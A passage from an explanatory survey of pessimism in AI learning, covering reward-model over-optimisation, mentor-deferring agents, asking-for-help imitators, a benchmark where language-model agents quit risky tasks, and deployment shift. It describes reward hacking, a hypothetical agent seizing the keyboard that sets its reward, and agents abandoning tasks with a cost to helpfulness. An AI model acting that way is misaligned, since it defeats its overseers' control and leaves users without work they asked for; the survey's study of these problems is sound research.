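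A reply's chances rise in a straight line with its score, and no reply can become more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as under the reference model. Take again the reply that the reference model writes once in a thousand times and that alone scores 1, while all others score 0. The chance of returning it is then:

| Samples | Best-of-N | Pessimism, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | about 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | about 1.1% |
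| 10,000 | 99.995% | about 1.1% |

This is the same trade-off between avoided harm and missed benefit that χPO makes.

For this method the bound, again without constants and logarithms, is

$$\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

once N is comfortably above 1/β. N doesn't appear in it, so more samples can't push the loss above that level. The best β is ε/√C, which in the example is 0.0025 and makes each term 0.04, for a total of 0.12. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below √C·ε/4, here 0.01, so only the constant is left to improve. As with χPO, the right β depends on C and ε, and a developer usually knows neither.

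### The gain depends on the reward model

The experiments used mathematics and chemistry questions, where checking an answer is easy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-N with a weak reward model called OASST first improved accuracy and then lost the improvement as N grew. Pessimism with a tuned β kept improving. At N = 8,192, accuracy changed by these percentages relative to the reference model:

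| Reward model | Mistral-7B, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimism | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1 | +4.2 | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM | +22.5 | +25.4 | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| LLAMA-RM | +58.3 | +57.3 | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM | +63.7 | +53.2 | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism turned a loss into a small gain with the weakest reward model, made little difference with the middle two, and lowered Mistral's result by 10 points with ARMO-RM. The standard errors are about 2 points for Mistral and 1 for Phi.

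The comparison also favors pessimism, because Huang and colleagues report the best β for each case but fix N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They say that best-of-N with a well-chosen N does about as well. They suspect this is because answers in these tasks are either right or wrong. The ideal policy then spreads its probability evenly over the correct answers, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal for such policies. They expect a larger gap on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whole proofs, but leave that to future work.

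Pessimism is therefore useful in practice when answers can't be checked, since anyone who can check them can find a good N without it. It prevents more computation from making the results worse, but it also gives a worse result whenever the reward model was already good.

### When every candidate scores zero

Huang and colleagues take the reward model as given. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study what a learner can do when it must also learn the reward, and they find a case in which pessimism fails outright.

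The method assumes that every reply is either good (1) or bad (0), that the true reward function belongs to a known class, and that the reference model writes a good reply to almost any prompt with at least some fixed probability. Each prompt in the training data comes with several labeled replies. Given a new prompt and a set of candidate replies, the pessimistic learner keeps every reward function in the class that both agrees with the data and assigns a 1 to at least one candidate. It then gives each candidate the lowest score that any of these functions assigns to it.

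Consider a world with endless prompts and only two possible replies, A and B. On every prompt but one, A is good and B may be either. On the one exception, B is good and A may be either. Nobody knows which prompt is the exception. As long as it hasn't turned up in training, any new prompt could be it:

| Possible case for the new prompt | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, B bad | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary prompt, B good | 1 | 1 |
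| The exception, A bad | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 |

Both replies score zero, so the learner has no basis for choosing, although A is good on all prompts but at most one.

Hanneke and colleagues replace the minimum with a tournament. The learner uses training pairs in which exactly one reply was good to learn to predict which of two replies is better. It then compares all the candidates in pairs and returns the one with the most wins. In the example, a rule that always prefers A is wrong on at most one prompt, and if that prompt is common enough to matter, it has probably appeared in training.

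The tournament also works with many candidates. Suppose 4 of 19 are good and the learner judges every mixed pair correctly. Each good reply beats all 15 bad ones, and a bad reply can beat at most the other 14, so a good reply always wins. Nineteen candidates are enough for a 95 percent success rate if the reference model writes a good reply a fifth of the time and training has made errors on mixed pairs rare enough.

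Hanneke and colleagues define the alignment dimension as the largest number of reply pairs for which the class allows every possible combination of winners. A finite amount of training data is enough exactly when this dimension is finite. In the example it is 1. If either reply could be the better one on each prompt, independently of the other prompts, the dimension would be infinite and no method could learn from finite data. Nobody has shown that human preferences over open-ended text have a small alignment dimension, or that they fit the other assumptions.

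One strict form of pessimism fails in this example because it treats every reward function as equally plausible until the data rule it out. A learner that used lower confidence bounds would do well, because after 1,000 prompts on which A was good every time, the lower bound on A's success rate is about 0.96. Even a strict worst-case learner could improve by judging whole policies instead of single replies, since choosing between A and B by coin toss is right at least half the time in every row of the table. Taking the minimum does work for another class that Hanneke and colleagues give, in which the replies to each prompt have a known order and the good ones come first, up to an unknown cutoff. The pessimistic learner picks the earliest candidate, which must be good, while learning a good-or-bad score in advance and then optimizing it fails.

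### A claim that conservatism backfires

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, make a broader charge, that cautious offline training makes reward hacking *worse* once a model goes on training against a learned reward. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open language model, with DPO at three values of β, where a higher β keeps the model closer to its reference. Each version then trained online on GSM8K problems against the average score of three small reward models. Sahoo and colleagues tracked the gap between this score and true accuracy, each relative to its starting value, and added up the area wherever the gap was positive:

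| β | Damage area |
|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 |

One hypothesis is that a high β narrows the range of the model's replies, that the reward models' scores for those replies diverge more, and that online training exploits the divergence.

The evidence for this is weak. Three unrelated numbers fall in ascending order by chance one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation can't have the p-value below 0.05 that Sahoo and colleagues claim. They report no repeat runs, although they recommend at least three to anyone who uses their benchmark.

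The results don't support the proposed mechanism either. The entropy of the replies should fall as β rises, but it was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three levels of β. The paper's proposition is that entropy never rises with β, but its proof derives that entropy never falls. The proof's direction is more natural, because a low β lets the model concentrate on the replies with the highest reward. Replies from the high-β model were also closer to the reward models' training data, not further away.

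The damage measure is doubtful. The gap was negative most of the time, and at the lowest β it reached about minus three million. The formula divides each quantity by its starting value plus a constant of about 0.0000001, so a first batch with no correct answers would produce numbers of that size. In that case, the areas would be a poor measure of how much hacking took place.

In the experiment, β sets the caution of the offline training and also multiplies the penalty that holds the model near its starting point during the online phase. Even a reliable difference between the three runs could therefore come from either effect. A fair test would give all three models the same online penalty and repeat each run several times.

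## Planning for the worst case and deferring to a person

A pessimistic reward score can make an assistant less likely to send a dubious reply, but the assistant still has to send something, and every candidate may be bad. An agent could instead defer to a *mentor*, a person or policy that its designers trust. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that plans for the worst case and can defer to a mentor. The agent is an idealization with unlimited computing power. Unlike an offline learner, it keeps learning while it acts, and it has a single life with no restarts.

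### The worst case among plausible worlds

The agent has a collection of *world-models*. Each is a program that reads the whole history so far and the next action, and returns probabilities for the next observation and reward. The agent also has a collection of models of the mentor's policy. Every model starts with a weight, and the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, as in Solomonoff induction. At each step, the agent does the following:

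1. It ranks the world-models by weight and takes them from the top until together they hold more than a set share of its belief. Call this share the *belief threshold*, ρ.
2. It finds each policy's lowest value in any of these models, and selects the policy whose lowest value is highest.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world.
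4. If the mentor's value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor decides. The mentor also decides if the agent's worst-case value is 0. Otherwise the agent follows its selected policy.

Suppose a customer of the web shop wants a refund paid to a new bank card. The assistant could pay it or offer store credit, and it has three world-models. Values run from 0 to 1:

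| World-model | Belief | Pay the new card | Store credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers often change cards | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Some of these requests are fraud | 0.22 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Most of these requests are fraud | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Averaged over all three models, paying the card is worth 0.79 and store credit is worth 0.57. With a belief threshold of 0.9, the assistant needs to consider only the first two models, whose combined belief is 0.92. The worst-case values are then 0.7 for paying the card and 0.5 for store credit, so it pays the card. At a threshold of 0.95, it must also include the third model, which lowers the worst-case value of paying the card to 0.1 and leaves store credit at 0.5, so it prefers store credit.

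Suppose the threshold is 0.95, the assistant is sure that the mentor would pay the card, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2. If the assistant draws the first world-model, the mentor's value is 0.4 above the assistant's worst case, so the assistant defers with probability 0.2. With the second model the probability is 0.1, and with the third it is 0. Overall, the assistant defers 16 percent of the time.

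When the mentor pays the card, the assistant learns from the result. Suppose no fraud report follows, and the three models gave that outcome probabilities of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.2. Their weights become 0.776, 0.205 and 0.019. The first two now have 0.98 of the total weight, so the assistant stops considering the third and will pay the next such refund itself if the values stay the same.

### What the agent probably won't cause

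The theorems assume that the true world is one of the world-models and the mentor's true policy is one of the mentor-models. They also assume that every reward the agent receives is above some positive constant, although a world-model may predict a reward of 0. Without this lower bound on rewards, the agent might defer forever because its worst-case value was 0.

Under these assumptions, Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy is in the limit at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring tends to 0. Neither result bounds how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for worlds this general, where a single action can be a trap.

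The safety result concerns *unprecedented* events, which have never happened in the agent's history. Let E be such an event, and suppose that a program of limited complexity could recognize it. Then

$$\Pr\big[\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}\big]\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\rho}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the starting weight of the true world-model μ. The proof uses a second world-model that matches μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Its starting weight is c_E times that of μ. As long as E hasn't happened, both models make the same predictions, so this ratio can't change. If the belief threshold is high enough to keep the second model in the set, any policy that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore chooses something else or lets the mentor decide. MOReL's designers had to build a halt state into their planning model,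 whereas here some world-model already contains one for every event that is simple enough.

The result is attractive because nobody has to describe E in advance, but the belief threshold must be very close to 1. Suppose each extra bit of program halves a model's starting weight, and it takes 20 bits to add the event and its consequence to μ. Then c_E is about one in a million. Letting the mentor make all the decisions at first could raise the weight of μ to perhaps one half, but would not change c_E. With that weight, keeping the chance of failure below 1 percent requires a threshold of at least 0.999999995.

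The guarantee also covers only the action that completes the event. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, although one earns 1 and the other 0.5. At any belief threshold, the agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time. It can therefore outperform its mentor, but an outside observer will also eventually become 99 percent sure that the coin isn't fair, which would rarely happen with the mentor alone. If the threshold is high, the mentor probably makes the choice that convinces the observer, after the agent has brought the count close to that point.

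Cohen gives a more intuitive case for the agent in a forum post with the paper's title (michaelcohen, 2020). An agent might consider two explanations of its reward: that it depends on how satisfied the operators are, or that it depends on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. Under the second explanation, the agent would gain by seizing the keyboard. But seizing it would upset the operators, so its worst-case value is low if the first explanation is also in the set. Cohen expects this argument to work with a much lower threshold than the theorem requires for averting a disaster. That seems plausible, since the argument needs only one fairly obvious explanation to stay in the set.

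### Does a safe agent ever act?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the main objection in a comment on michaelcohen's post. He thought it unclear whether any method that uses no information about human values could rule out all catastrophes and still be useful enough to replace other techniques. At a threshold high enough for safety, the agent might always defer. Cohen had conceded much of this in the post, writing that a safe agent might never become much better than a human.

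The performance theorems partly answer the objection. At any fixed threshold below 1, the probability of deferring tends to 0, so the agent can't defer at every step forever. In summarizing the paper, Shah goes further and says the agent consults the mentor only finitely often. The theorem doesn't show this, because a probability of 1/t at step t also tends to 0, yet the expected number of queries is infinite. The theorem would also still hold if the agent needed a million years to become independent, so it doesn't fully answer the objection.

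The proof of the safety result suggests why the wait could be long. For the shop's first order from Greenland, there is also a world-model in which serving the order ruins everything. No observation can refute that model until somebody serves such an order, so the mentor has to serve the first one. With a threshold of 0.999999995, the agent must include every model with a weight above five in a billion. Most of the simple new events that are disasters in these models are presumably harmless in reality.

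Cohen and Hutter's agent is tractable only if the class of world-models is very simple. Cohen suspects that the most powerful approximations would replace exact Bayesian reasoning with ordinary machine learning, but he acknowledges that this might ruin the safety results.

### An imitator that asks for help

A cautious agent doesn't need a reward if its only task is to do what a trusted person would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies the same kind of pessimism to imitation. Its imitator keeps a posterior over models of the person, the *demonstrator*. It considers every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the more probable ones. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

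Suppose two models of the shop's staff remain:

| | Pay refund | Ask for order number | Close the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Imitator | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 0.7, so it asks for help 30 percent of the time. If the true demonstrator is one of the models under consideration, the imitator's probability of taking any action unaided is never higher than the demonstrator's probability of taking that action, so it never does on its own what the demonstrator would never do. The true demonstrator stays under consideration forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight.

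Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each client wants four features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star, to appear with particular frequencies, and quits if the recommendations clearly depart from those frequencies. The imitator began with about half a million models of the travel agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients requested recommendations in three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4 percent of their requests.

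The proven bounds are far weaker than this result. One theorem limits the expected sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking. If all the models in the simulation began with equal weight, that limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. Another theorem shows that events unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. Even under generous assumptions (two actions, a thousand steps, a starting weight of one half for the true demonstrator and an α of 0.05), that bound is informative only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability below about 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰. The exact guarantee for things the demonstrator would never do is more useful.

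That guarantee would also fix a weakness of the KL penalty, which barely constrains an optimizer in novel situations if the reference model is an ordinary imitator. Cohen and colleagues show that if the reference model is the asking imitator, a policy's KL divergence from it is at least as large as the policy's divergence from the trusted people, so limiting the first also limits the second. This again holds only if the people's true policy remains under consideration. When the models disagree, there may be no policy that satisfies the limit, so the trained agent must be free to take no action and ask. An ensemble of networks might approximate the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the plausible explanations. They have good reason to hesitate, because the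 networks in an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer, as in the example of the boiler's safety cutoff.

### Asking when nothing similar has come up

Both designs assume that the truth is among the agent's models, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often unrealistic. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids Bayesian inference and judges an input's familiarity by distance. At each step the agent receives an input x and chooses an action, which has some chance of avoiding catastrophe. The product of these chances over T steps is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on all of them. The agent never observes the chances and learns only from the mentor's answers.

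Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the mentor's answers carry over to similar cases. Let m(x) be the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, a) the chance that action a avoids catastrophe. Then for any other input x′,

$$\big|\mu(x,m(x))-\mu(x,m(x'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\|x-x'\|$$

The algorithm learns a policy from the mentor's answers and normally follows it. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor ever chose the same action for a nearby input, and asks the mentor if not. Suppose an assistant uses this algorithm to handle refunds for damaged goods, its mentor has approved refunds of 20 and 45 euros, and "nearby" means within 30 euros. The assistant pays a refund of 60 euros without asking, but asks about one of 400 euros.

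This assumption alone isn't enough. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with a different safe action. The agent can't ask about most sections, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and the risks accumulate. The positive result therefore also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, which has no catastrophes. The agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks then both tend to 0 as T grows.

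An agent that does nothing useful can easily avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to earning reward in worlds where some mistakes are permanent. They also point out that Cohen and Hutter's performance guarantee compares the agent with the mentor only from the agent's current situation. An agent that had already caused an irreversible disaster would still meet the guarantee, because the mentor couldn't do any better from there. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor that starts from the same initial state and follows its own sequence of states, so an early disaster counts against the agent at every later step. Even by this stricter standard, the agent's average loss per step tends to 0.

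How fast depends on n, the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and other factors, the number of queries grows with

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

Over a million steps, that is 3 percent if n is 1 and 53 percent if n is 10. With ten dimensions, the share would fall to 10 percent only after 10²² steps. Representing a customer's message takes far more than ten dimensions, so for language the theorem shows that learning without disasters is possible in principle, but not that it is practical.

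The agent must also recognize which situations are similar. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimeters wide, which usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped between those two sizes, an agent that compared spots by size alone would wrongly treat them as similar.

### Slow and mistaken mentors

In all of these models, the mentor answers immediately and without effort, but a real mentor needs time. If the shop handles 12,000 requests a day and its assistant asks the staff about 4 percent of them, the rate in the travel simulation, the staff get 480 questions, which take 40 hours a day at five minutes each. Plaut and colleagues count queries separately from lost reward because it is unclear how to weigh one against the other, and their theorems don't allow for a delay before the answer. A customer can wait an hour for a refund,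 but a heating controller that waits for an answer on a freezing night leaves the boiler as it is, which may be the dangerous option.

Mentors also make mistakes, and the guarantees only ensure that the agent does about as well as its mentor. If a mentor avoids disaster in 99.9 percent of the decisions that an agent hands over, the chance that a thousand such decisions all go well is only 37 percent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it. For Cohen and Hutter's agent, a mentor's mistake also sets a precedent. Once the mentor has deleted the order database, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't do so.

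A mentor who doesn't earn the best possible reward is a smaller problem. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent can still learn to act optimally if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result requires a finite number of states and hypotheses.

It also matters whether the mentor acts or only approves. Cohen and Hutter warn that a supervisor may not recognize that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the supervisor would never produce it. Their agent asks the mentor to choose the action, so it relies only on the mentor's own behavior, while an assistant that asks permission to carry out a plan relies on the mentor's ability to judge somebody else's plan.

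### Pessimism about selected questions

Cohen's later proposal, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, replaces the set of world-models with a second network, the adversary. The adversary learns a world-model that gives the agent as little reward as possible while still predicting the recorded observations and rewards almost as well as the best available model. The agent then trains inside this world-model. The less accurate the world-model is allowed to be, the more pessimistic the agent becomes. The method resembles adversarial reward estimation, except that the adversary models the whole world and not only the reward.

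Cohen uses the design to outline a *safety case* (a structured argument that a system is safe) for an agent that doesn't lie. The developers supply data in which lies always earn the minimum reward. These data fit a world in which every lie earns the minimum, and the adversary has a reason to choose that world even if the most probable explanation is that people punish only the lies they notice. The agent can try subtle lies in that world during training and find that they fail too, so the policy has already been trained on actions that the agent has never taken in the real world.

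The argument depends on two conditions that would be hard to check. First, the adversary's training has to find the world in which undetectable lies fail, although nothing in the data favors it over other bleak worlds. Second, the data must contain no successful lies. If human raters have rewarded a few falsehoods they didn't notice, a world that punishes all lies fits the data less well, and the adversary may have to abandon it.

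If an adversary can find a plausible disaster behind every action, the agent can't act. Cohen suggests adding data that show some actions to be harmless, and being pessimistic only about selected questions. For example, the agent would assume the worst about whether it is telling a lie, but not about far-fetched possibilities, such as God hating people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This would remove much of the drawback that worried Shah. It would also lose part of the original appeal, because someone must decide in advance which questions call for caution, and the agent would not guard against dangers nobody had thought of. Cohen adds that an agent that is too pessimistic at least fails gracefully. That is true of an assistant that can safely stop working, but a heating controller that stopped could let a house freeze.

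### Language models that may quit

None of these designs has run on a language model, but developers can instruct one to stop when it is unsure. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested this with 12 models on 144 tasks. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and patient records. The instructions were harmless but left out something important. For example, one user wanted to give a delivery person named Alice Smith access to a house but didn't make clear which Alice Smith. The simulator also steered events toward situations where agents tend to fail.

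Each model ran with three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, and the second said that the agent could quit at any time. The third said that it *must* quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences, or if it needed more information to act safely. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table compares the first prompt with the third for five of the models:

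| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Over all 12 models, the strict prompt raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents tend to continue a task unless the prompt gives firm instructions on when to stop.

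The small average loss of helpfulness is misleading. The six proprietary models, which quit more often, lost about 0.10 on average, and GPT-4o lost 0.31. The six open-weight runs, most of which rarely quit, gained 0.04, which raised the overall average. The score also gives credit for unfinished tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 percent of its tasks, so a perfect 3 on all the others would have given it an average of 0.83. Its actual average was 1.03, so abandoned tasks also earned points, perhaps for work done before quitting or for a clear explanation. A user who needed the task done would probably rate these abandoned tasks lower.

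All 144 tasks were designed to be risky and ambiguous, so the experiment can't show how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon ordinary work. Quitting also ends the task, whereas the theoretical agents get an answer from the mentor and learn from it. GPT-5 was safer without any option to quit than most of the other models were with the strict prompt, and it quit only 12 percent of the time when told to. The scores can't show whether it had less reason to quit or was worse at noticing when it should.

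## When the world changes after the data were collected

The guarantees for pessimistic learners assume that the policy acts in the same world that produced its data. A *deployment change* is a difference between the world that produced the data and the one where the policy acts. Ni and colleagues distinguish such changes from gaps in the data, which exist even if the world stays the same. A pessimistic agent avoids actions that look unfamiliar because of a gap, but a deployment change can make an action dangerous while it still looks familiar.

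### Four kinds of change

Any part of the problem can change. Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, start from a general description in which states, actions, transitions, rewards and observations can all vary over time. Suppose the web shop uses an agent, trained on a log of past maintenance work, to look after its servers. Four kinds of change affect it differently:

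| Change | Example | What a pessimistic policy does |
|---|---|---|
| New states | The shop buys a type of server that the log doesn't contain | Finds every action unfamiliar and relies on extrapolation |
| Changed consequences | An update makes a routine command destructive | Keeps using the command with full confidence |
| Changed goals | The owner now cares more about electricity than speed | Pursues the old goal with full confidence |
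| New actions | The software gains a "dry run" that shows what a command would delete | Avoids the dry run |

Pessimism handles only one of these changes as intended, the addition of a new action. The log has no rows for the dry run, so the agent avoids it and loses only its benefit. That loss can still be serious, because the dry run is also the safest action.

If the goal changes, the log still records correctly what follows each action, and only the rewards are wrong. A developer who notices can recalculate the rewards and retrain the agent, as Yu and colleagues did when they used data from a simulated cheetah running to teach it to jump. If nobody notices, the agent's margins stay as narrow as before, because they measure its uncertainty about the old reward.

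Ada and colleagues study changes that come only from outside factors, but a policy can also make its own data obsolete. If an assistant pays a certain kind of refund without asking questions, dishonest customers will learn to request it, and the fraud rate will rise above the rate in the log.

### The outdated command

Changed consequences are the hardest case for pessimism. Suppose the maintenance agent often runs a command that empties a folder of temporary files. The log contains 10,000 uses, all successful. Then an update makes the shop's software store new orders in that folder, so the command now deletes them. The agent could also check the documentation first, which would reveal the problem, but the log contains only five cases of that, also all successful. Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05 gives these margins:

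| | Recorded uses | Average reward | Margin | Lower bound | True value after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the command | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.014 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Check the documentation first | 5 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

A learner that compared averages would rate the two equally. The pessimistic learner runs the command, so in this example its caution makes things worse. Its lower bound is still correct for the old software. But the margin depends on the number of rows, not their age, and even a row from yesterday may describe software that no longer exists.

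The other methods also favor running the command without checking the documentation. Checking accounts for 0.05 percent of the recorded actions, so a support threshold of 1 percent rules it out, and CQL lowers its value. The members of an ensemble trained on 10,000 identical results will agree about the command. If a language model's reference model imitates the log, always checking would add 7.6 nats of KL divergence, compared with 0.0005 for always running the command. An agent that asks a mentor only in unfamiliar situations wouldn't ask either, because nothing in its input has changed.

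Adding new results to the log corrects the estimate slowly. Even if a developer recomputed the bounds after every use, the command would have to destroy orders almost 15,000 times before its lower bound fell below 0.39.

### Giving old data less weight

One repair is to discount old observations. Suppose each use of the command counts 0.99 times as much as the next one. The *effective sample size*, meaning the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same margin, is then at most

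$$\frac{(\sum_i 0.99^i)^2}{\sum_i 0.99^{2i}}=\frac{1+0.99}{1-0.99}=199$$

The margin therefore stays near 0.10 however long the log grows. After the update, the command now has to fail 72 times before the agent switches to checking the documentation. That is far fewer than 15,000, but the improvement is of little use if a single failure destroys the day's orders.

Discounting doesn't change the agent's first decision after the update. The command's lower bound is still 0.90, compared with 0.39 for checking. Measuring age in days instead of uses doesn't help, because both records age at the same rate. If every row loses 1 percent of its weight per day, the command still has 2,000 times as much evidence as checking and always has the narrower margin.

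Discounting also weakens the pessimistic guarantee when nothing changes. The guarantee limits the agent's loss relative to the command to about 0.03 with the full log, but only to about 0.19 with discounting, and more data can't lower that second limit. Discounting also hides rare failures. A failure 500 uses ago has a weight of less than 0.01 percent in the average, so a command that fails once in a thousand uses soon looks perfect again after each failure.

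A discount suits gradual change better. If the command's success rate fell by 0.001 with each use, the discounted average would be about 0.10 too high, because its evidence is 99 uses old on average. A faster discount would reduce this error but widen the margin, so choosing how fast to discount requires guessing the speed of the change.

### Planning for the worst nearby world

*Distributionally robust* learning prepares for a change before it happens. The learner estimates the transition probabilities P̂ from the log, considers every world within a chosen distance c of them, and picks the policy that does best in the worst of these worlds:

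$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{where } D\big(P(\cdot|s,a),\hat P(\cdot|s,a)\big)\le c\ \text{ for all } s,a$$

D is a measure of distance between probability distributions. This approach resembles the pessimistic methods that plan for the worst model consistent with the data, but their sets of models shrink as data accumulate. Here c can stay the same even with unlimited data, because it allows for changes in the world as well as ignorance about it.

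The choice of D determines whether the worst case can include outcomes that never occurred in the data. A common choice is the KL divergence of P from P̂, which is infinite if an outcome has some probability under P but none under P̂. After 10,000 successes and no failures, the estimated chance of failure is zero, so the worst case under a KL limit is another success, however large c is. Total variation distance allows outcomes that never occurred. With c = 0.1, the learner assumes that the command could destroy the orders one time in ten.

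Even then, it may prefer the command. If both options could fail completely, a distance of c reduces both lower bounds equally and leaves their order unchanged. Suppose somebody tells the learner that checking the documentation at worst wastes some time and still earns 0.9. The rewards for checking then span only 0.1 instead of 1, so its margin shrinks from 0.61 to 0.06. The worst-case values become about 0.986 − c for the command and 0.939 − 0.1c for checking, and the agent checks first once c exceeds about 0.05. Most of this improvement comes from knowing that reading a manual does little harm, which the agent can't learn from the log.

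Large distances greatly reduce the estimated value of long sequences. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step, γ is 0.99, and a disaster would end all further reward. Without robustness, the agent's future is worth 100. If it assumes a 10 percent chance of disaster at every step, its future is worth only 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 9. The agent then plans as if hardly anything beyond the next ten steps mattered, so it will neglect work whose benefits come later, such as preventive maintenance.

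A developer cannot determine the right distance from a log that covers only one version of the software. A log that spans many updates would help, because the developer could measure how far the results moved after each one. If the log covers 20 updates and the next one is a random draw from the same kind, the chance that it causes a larger shift than any of the 20 is only 1 in 21. But that assumes the next update will be like the earlier ones, and this assumption could fail just as the original one did.

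### Forecasting the change

If earlier changes follow a pattern, an agent can try to predict the next one instead of preparing for the worst. Ada and colleagues do this for faulty observations. Their agent learns from clean data, but during deployment each component of its observation can be off by an unknown amount that stays constant within an episode and changes between episodes. For example, a thermometer might read two degrees too high all day. The house behaves as before, but the boiler now needs a different setting when the thermometer reads 19 degrees.

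Their method, FORL, leaves the trained policy alone and corrects its input in three steps:

1. Before a series of episodes, a general-purpose forecasting model called Lag-Llama predicts the coming errors from past ones. It needs no training on the task.
2. During an episode, a diffusion model (a network that generates samples by removing noise) proposes states that fit the agent's recent movements. It uses only *changes* in the observations, since a constant error cancels out of them. If a robot in a maze moves north for three steps and hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of some wall.
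3. For each component of the state, FORL takes the forecast sample that lies closest to one of the proposed states.

The tests took errors from real time series and added them to eight simulated tasks. The table gives average scores over five such series, with five seeds each:

| Task | No correction | Forecast only | FORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 10.0 | 37.2 | 74.1 |
| Large maze | 3.5 | 7.1 | 38.8 |
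| Small ant maze | 16.1 | 44.9 | 75.1 |
| Medium ant maze | 18.9 | 42.1 | 48.7 |
| Large ant maze | 6.0 | 12.0 | 34.6 |
| Large ant maze (OGBench) | 12.0 | 21.2 | 42.2 |
| Kitchen | 13.8 | 18.1 | 21.3 |
| Moving one block | 0.1 | 5.2 | 45.7 |

Using a forecast alone can lower the score, as it did on two of the five series in the kitchen environment, from 16.6 to 7.2 and from 18.5 to 2.8. The diffusion model limits this damage. It also works without past errors to forecast from, and in that case it performed about as well as the methods that had a forecast.

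The large maze also gives direct evidence about conservative policies. Without correction, TD3+BC scored 3.0 and RORL, an offline method built to withstand disturbed observations, scored 2.8. With FORL's corrections, they scored 34.4 and 71.9 respectively. RORL's training therefore helped, but only after FORL had corrected for the change.

FORL would not help with the outdated command. It assumes that the errors are additive and that the dynamics and rewards do not change. It also needs the true errors from earlier episodes to make its forecasts. Ada and colleagues plan to extend it to other distortions of the observations. A command with new effects would be harder to handle, because the diffusion model infers the agent's position from the old effects of its actions.

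### When every action is unfamiliar

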